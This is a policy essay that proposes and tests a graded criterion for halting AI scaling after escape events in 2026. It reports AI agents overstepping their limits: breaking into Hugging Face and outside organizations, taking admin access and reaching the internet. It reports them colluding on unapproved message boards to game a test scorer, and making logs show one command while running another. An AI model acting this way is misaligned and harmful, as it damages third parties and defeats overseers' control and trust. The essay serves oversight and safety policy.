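The people who rule on an event need to see what happened, and until recently few outsiders could. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that Anthropic was giving a team from METR roughly the same access as employees. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

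Anthropic and OpenAI have different terms on publishing. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

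In METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Redactions should matter less for a ruling on an escape, because an agent's connection to somebody else's server is rarely a trade secret and the server's owner also has records.

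Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and isn't independent in the way an accountant must be. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but bank examiners have government authority.

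The criticism is fair about authority, since none of the announced arrangements appears to let an assessor stop a training run. It is less convincing about independence, because METR publicly contradicted Anthropic about the research threshold five days before Anthropic said it had met that threshold. The timing may be a coincidence. Even so, six people who can read the logs and publish their disagreement are a useful check on a ruling, if someone else has the power to enforce the ruling.

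### Stopping, ruling and restarting

The draft criterion can now cover the days when nobody is sure:

A possible halting event immediately stops all runs that give the model similar access, and any further scaling. Named people outside the training program must rule within seven days on whether it was a halting event, and if they don't, it counts as one. After a halting event, work restarts only once they accept a written finding of its cause and remedy.

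The first sentence covers runs already under way because in Rennes the stopping rules limited only the next dose increase, and the other volunteers got another dose at the same level. Customers could go on using the model for work that doesn't give it such access. Whoever is on duty should be able to order the stop without first persuading the head of the training run, because the agents would keep running during that discussion.

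Stopping for every doubtful event could take up much of a developer's time. If a developer has one after every ten days of work on average, and each ruling takes the full seven days, work stops for 41 percent of the time. Two-day rulings reduce that to 17 percent. If better records cut doubtful events to one every 100 days of work, even seven-day rulings would stop work for less than 7 percent of the time. The developer therefore has a good reason to keep complete logs, since many doubts about an escape come from missing logs.

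Seven days should usually be enough to establish what a model did, though perhaps not why. If the panel decides that the event doesn't count, work resumes the same day and the event stays on file. The panel could decide by majority and consist of two people from the company's security or safety staff and one outsider, none of whom has a bonus that depends on the training run. They should deliberate without the training team. ANSM, the French medicines agency, let the experts it had convened to investigate the BIA 10-2474 trial agree on their conclusions in closed sessions, without its own staff or the official observers. This was a sensible precaution because ANSM had approved the trial.

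Restarting needs its own condition because a partial repair can look like a complete one. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that, before the Hugging Face break-in, agents crashed an OpenAI service they had compromised. OpenAI rebuilt the service, unintentionally wiping the agents' message board, and the agents then found another way to the internet. The rebuild fixed a real fault, but a requirement to record why the service had crashed might have led OpenAI to the agents.

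A finding of cause should rest on experiments where possible. OpenAI's guidelines call for two kinds. Researchers can remove one part of the training to see whether the misbehavior disappears, or rerun the model from a point before it went wrong to see how often it repeats the misbehavior. Even a careful explanation can be wrong, and Anthropic's first account of its own break-ins held up for only six weeks, so the finding should also state what evidence would overturn it.

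Sometimes investigators won't find the cause, and it would be unreasonable to keep the developer stopped forever. Clinical trials can also resume without certainty about the cause, as Intellia's main trial did under added precautions. An AI developer in this position should have to list the plausible causes and provide a remedy for each. If an escape may have come from a badly configured network or from a habit the model learned in training, the developer should have to fix both. Replays can test the remedies, but a few hundred without an escape can't show that escapes have become rare.

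Westover raises another problem with safety cases that applies equally to this clause. If developers have to stop when a model does something alarming, they have a reason to avoid tasks that might lead it to do so. A team worried about a seven-day stop could run fewer cybersecurity tests. The exemption for fake systems inside the assigned environment helps, but a developer could still avoid the harder tests, so the panel should look at what the developer has stopped testing as well as at what went wrong.

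## The criterion tested on three halts of 2026

The draft criterion now has enough clauses to try on real cases. Put together, they read:

> 1. The developer grades each case in which an AI agent gains or tries to gain unauthorized access to a computer system outside its assigned environment. A case is grade 1 if a control blocked the attempt, grade 2 if the agent gained access but did not use it, grade 3 if the agent used the access or entered a third party's system, grade 4 if the agent did serious damage or disabled oversight, and grade 5 if irreversible large-scale harm followed.
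> 2. Scaling halts after one event of grade 3 or higher, or when the rate of grade 2 events exceeds a limit the developer set before the runs began.
> 3. An event counts, even if the environment was faulty, unless records show that software other than the model issued the command.
> 4. An event counts no matter when someone discovers it. Its discovery reopens the clearance of the model involved and of every model the developer has built since.
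> 5. A possible halting event immediately stops all runs that give the model similar access, and any further scaling. Named people outside the training program must decide within seven days whether it was a halting event, and if they don't, it counts as one. After a halting event, work restarts only once they accept a written finding of its cause and remedy.
> 6. The version of this criterion in force when a training run begins governs that run and the model it produces. The developer may tighten the criterion at any time, including for runs under way. It may loosen the criterion only for later runs, and only with written consent from a named body outside the company.

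OpenAI paused work in the summer of 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic put off a training run in November. Neither company was following a rule like this one, so the question is whether the criterion would have stopped them at a sensible time and for a good reason. The summer pause is the easiest test because anyone choosing halting events in late 2026 would have had the Hugging Face break-in in mind, and a rule usually fits the case that inspired it.

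### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before the break-in, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied its requirements to what a model could do, not to anything a model had done.

The attack grew out of a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to attack a program through one particular flaw and was told it would fail if it used any other method. But an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be attacked through the specified flaw.

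Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, went to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for each other. "We've found other agents!" one reasoned. Between July 8 and 13 they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

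The agents mainly wanted to cheat the test's automatic scorer. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task without solving it, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had gotten the answer. So they hoped to find other test runs at Hugging Face that would reveal how the scorer worked. Stealing solutions seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had none. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

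The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

Contact between agents made a large difference. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6 percent of them used the message board. But of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 percent quickly took part. Selection explains some of this, because the agents that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat. Still, an evaluator who tested the same agents one at a time could have recorded a low rate of misbehavior without learning what they would do together.

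Under the draft criterion, the break-in was at least grade 3 as soon as an agent entered Hugging Face's systems, even though it fell short of California's threshold for mandatory reporting. It may have been grade 4, because in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had made the record show one command while they ran another. The cases the investigators found were all small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. Panel members might disagree about whether this was disabling oversight or practice, but either grade halts scaling.

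The test environment clearly contributed. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether the nature of the test had played a part, and they concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't excuse the event under the draft, because the agents issued the commands. Nor could OpenAI put it all down to an experimental model. An internal research model accounted for about 95 percent of the activity, but the other 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public was already using. (OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters for the test.)

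The draft works less well for an earlier event. On June 26, eleven days before the test began, agents found a way to get full administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that supplied them with software packages. The draft covers only systems outside the agents' assigned environment, and this one was arguably inside it because they were allowed to fetch packages from it. An engineer who wanted to keep going could therefore argue that nothing on the list had happened. The clause should cover any access beyond what the developer granted, including a more powerful role on a permitted system.

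With that repair, the June takeover would have been a possible halting event. If OpenAI had noticed it the same day, the panel would have had to rule by July 3. If the panel had ruled that the takeover counted, the July test could not have started until the panel had accepted an explanation and a remedy.

Another gap is harder to close. Agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. An agent may not need any extra access to leave a message, so unapproved communication between agents probably needs its own entry on the list.

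Better wording would not have helped without monitoring, which the main model lacked. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, ten days after agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The attack had faded well before then, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended and partly because the agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer.

The outside investigation could not have supplied the finding of cause that the draft requires before a restart. It covered seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the planned fixes were good enough. The investigators had six days on site and could not question the main model. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although Sol had taken part in the attack.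 They acknowledge they can't rule out that Sol misled them.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. By August 18 the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

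The Astra pause had the clearest basis in a rule OpenAI had already written. According to Fortune (2026), the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also described the slower work on Astra as required by the framework. The framework's wording is a little weaker, since it requires work on a Critical model to stop only if the safeguards aren't good enough. But OpenAI acted cautiously by pausing when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, rather than waiting for a firm result.

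OpenAI made a fresh judgment when it paused for two weeks. It gave several reasons for its new urgency about safeguards, including the break-in, the early evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. All of this may be true, and sensible people often decide this way, but when a company pauses for several reasons at once, outsiders can't tell which of them would be enough next time.

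For one stated reason, the draft criterion would have required a broader halt, with OpenAI stopping every run with similar access, and all further scaling, until people outside the training program accepted a finding of cause. The hold on its largest run came closest to meeting this requirement. OpenAI planned to train and evaluate at a smaller scale first, to test its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Investigators in a drug trial might similarly treat more patients at a lower dose before trying a higher one.

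OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. It had used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. But it announced the pause only after resuming, on the same day as the rewrite of its framework. The findings from METR and Redwood came out eight days later, too late to affect the decision to resume.

Outsiders disagreed about how significant the episode was. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the break-in a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic held that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for such a pause. That was surprisingly confident, given that Anthropic had found three break-ins by its own models less than a month earlier.

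### A model reaches the internet in September

OpenAI's next halt began with a much smaller event. On September 20, an agent training on search tasks was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. It tried to reach a live search engine and failed, but then found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and people began reviewing it three minutes later, according to the Chinese news report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026).

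By then OpenAI had written a safety case, in which it assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). In August it had also published its 30-minute limit for clearing critical alerts.

The automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was critical, the reviewers let the run continue for about two hours longer than the August rule allowed. Press coverage understandably focused on this, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) put the failed kill switch in its headline.

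The blocked attempt to reach a search engine was grade 1. Contacting the chatbot was grade 3 because it belonged to someone else, but that grade is debatable. The chatbot's owner had opened it to the public, and an engineer could fairly object that asking a chatbot a question is nothing like breaking into a company. OpenAI rated the event as less severe than its earlier incidents.

The objection confuses the owner's permission with the developer's. The chatbot's owner had opened it to visitors, but OpenAI hadn't given its agent permission to leave the contained environment. During a contained run, access should count as authorized only if both the developer and the system's owner have agreed. This requirement isn't explicit in the draft and should be.

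On that reading, the event halts scaling, which seems right even though nobody was harmed. The model had done something its safety argument assumed it couldn't do, so the argument no longer supported the next step. The panel would also have identified the cause quickly, since the restrictions had a gap but the model found and used it.

OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, but on September 20 it stopped only the affected run. About five days later, it paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Under the draft, OpenAI would have stopped similar runs as soon as reviewers saw a possible halting event, which they did within 20 minutes.

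A written rule would also have made the reason for the wider pause clearer. OpenAI's incident report tied the pause to the September 20 escape. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys for government data, though they collected only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online.

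Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, added that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, the failed attempt was grade 1. If agents used the developer keys without permission, that was grade 3, and the draft would have required a halt whenever OpenAI learned of it. So OpenAI may have had two grounds for halting that week. Its leaders may have weighed both, or the disclosures may have made it harder to keep training, but outsiders can't tell.

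No government ordered the pause. Donald Trump told reporters that week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI set its own terms for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and run more attack tests on the system. These terms are better than a fixed number of days because they concern the fault that caused the problem. OpenAI had also added controls in two independent layers, so a single mistake should no longer let a model out. But the company judged for itself whether it had met the terms. It expects to pause again as AI develops.

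### A stop that needs no ruling

By November, OpenAI had adopted a rule based on the September event, under which any training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A person can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must then end within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞.

The automatic stop is the closest AI has come to a yes-or-no halting event. Nobody has to grade the connection, decide what the model intended or convene a panel, because OpenAI simplified the environment. When some training jobs could use the internet and others couldn't, somebody had to check whether a particular connection was allowed. Once no job can use it, every connection is a violation. A developer can therefore get a clear line by banning a whole class of actions, without improving its severity scale.

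This ban is well suited to training but much less so to a model in general use. A customer's agent often needs the internet to do its work, so the same ban would make many products useless. Even in training, some skills may be harder to teach without live websites.

The rule stops only one job, so if a faulty detector triggers it by mistake, the developer loses some computing time and restarts, whereas a mistaken halt to all scaling could last a week. OpenAI can therefore use a very sensitive alarm for a single job. The draft criterion could use the same alarm to start its seven-day ruling. The run would stop automatically, and people would then decide what the event means for the next model.

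This depends on the monitoring and shutdown machinery working, and in September it didn't. If monitoring catches 95 percent of connections and the shutdown succeeds 95 percent of the time, about one connection in ten will still continue (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10). The developer can measure the shutdown's reliability by staging harmless connections. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 successful drills in a row to be 95 percent confident that the shutdown fails less than 1 percent of the time. That is tedious but feasible, provided the drills vary.

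The 35-second limit addresses only part of September's delay, because it starts when someone gives the order to stop. Detection had already taken up to 15 minutes, and the run then continued for two and a half hours. A working automatic stop would remove most of the delay, but the developer would still have to shorten the time before the alert.

### Anthropic's threshold and its six-week delay

Anthropic's case differs because the company reported no new escape or attack. On November 10, it had declared its research threshold met because of its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. On November 30, Amodei announced that the next model's initial training would start in January, at least six weeks late. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of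 their weights. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other work, including alignment projects.

It is unclear whether the threshold determination led to the delay. The two announcements came 20 days apart, and the delayed run would have produced the kind of future model that the determination was about. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei ruled out a specific safety or security incident as the reason and said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The determination could still have led to the delay, because reaching a capability threshold isn't an incident.

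There is some evidence that Anthropic's policy didn't force the delay. The policy requires a delay only in two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing, and Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary. The speed of AI progress may have led to both the delay and the determination that the threshold had been met. Anthropic based the determination on that speed, and in September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already argued for slowing down, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer.

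So the delay looks like a fresh judgment, even though a written threshold existed. The written policy apparently hadn't changed since July, but Anthropic's view of pausing certainly had. In August it had argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

This can be good, since people should be able to respond to evidence that no rule anticipated, but it is hard for anyone else to rely on. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. If the company had published a halting criterion, its new shareholders and everyone else would have known what sort of event would make it stop.

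The draft criterion would not have halted scaling in response to the November determination, because no agent had entered a system and there was nothing to grade or attribute. The criterion covers only failures of containment, but faster progress can be dangerous without one. If AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving their successors, people may have too little time to test each model before the next one arrives, even if nothing visibly goes wrong. It would be a serious mistake for a developer to continue scaling just because the criterion had not been met.

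Adding the research threshold to the list of halting events would be a poor remedy, because a panel would have no event to investigate and no fault to repair, so it couldn't say when work should restart.

A separate rule about readiness would work better. Once a developer declares the threshold met, it could start its next large training run only after named safeguards were in place and someone outside the training program had checked them. Amodei wants a similar law. As Ortutay describes it, the government would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Under such a rule, Anthropic could start in January only if its security and alignment work had succeeded, which is a harder condition to meet than the minimum delay it announced.

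The draft would have affected Anthropic much earlier in the year for a different reason. On July 24 the company found that its models had broken into three outside organizations. Those were events of grade 3 or higher, so Anthropic would have had to halt scaling that day and reopen the clearance of every model it had built since. The break-in it found in August would have required the same. The November run could then have gone ahead only if people outside the training program accepted an explanation of the break-ins.

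Outside experts mostly discussed whether Anthropic should be the one to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The delay can still be sincere, and somebody has to go first, but a company in the lead can wait six weeks more easily than one that is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, with little argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. A halting criterion is useful partly because nobody has to share that confidence to use it.

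### The three halts compared

The entries for the draft criterion assume the two corrections to its wording, so it covers excess access to permitted systems and requires permission from both the developer and the system's owner.

| Question | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had the company written beforehand? | Safeguards required during development of a Critical model | A safety case that assumed no internet access; a 30-minute rule for critical alerts; an automatic shutdown | A research threshold, with a required delay in only two situations |
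| What happened? | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face; separately, Astra showed possible Critical cyber ability | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | Anthropic declared the threshold met, then delayed its next training run |
| Grade under the draft | 3, arguably 4 | 3, though mild | None |
| Cause | The models' willingness to cheat, encouraged by impossible tasks and weak isolation | The model used a gap in the network restrictions | No event to attribute; the link between determination and delay is unclear |
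| When did the company find it? | By July 21, at least ten days after the attack began | Within 15 minutes | Not applicable; the determination was partly a forecast |
| Who decided to halt? | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What ended the halt? | OpenAI's own judgment that its safeguards had improved; its largest run was still on hold on August 18 | OpenAI's own checks on the repair, on October 1 | Still in force in early December; training due to start in January at the earliest |
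| Rule or fresh judgment? | A rule for Astra, judgment for the two-week pause | Rules for the affected run, which OpenAI carried out late; judgment for the wider pause | Judgment |
| What would the draft have done? | Halted scaling on discovery of the break-in, or in June if OpenAI had noticed the earlier takeover | Halted scaling on September 20, about five days before the wider pause | Nothing in November, but it would have halted scaling in July over earlier break-ins |
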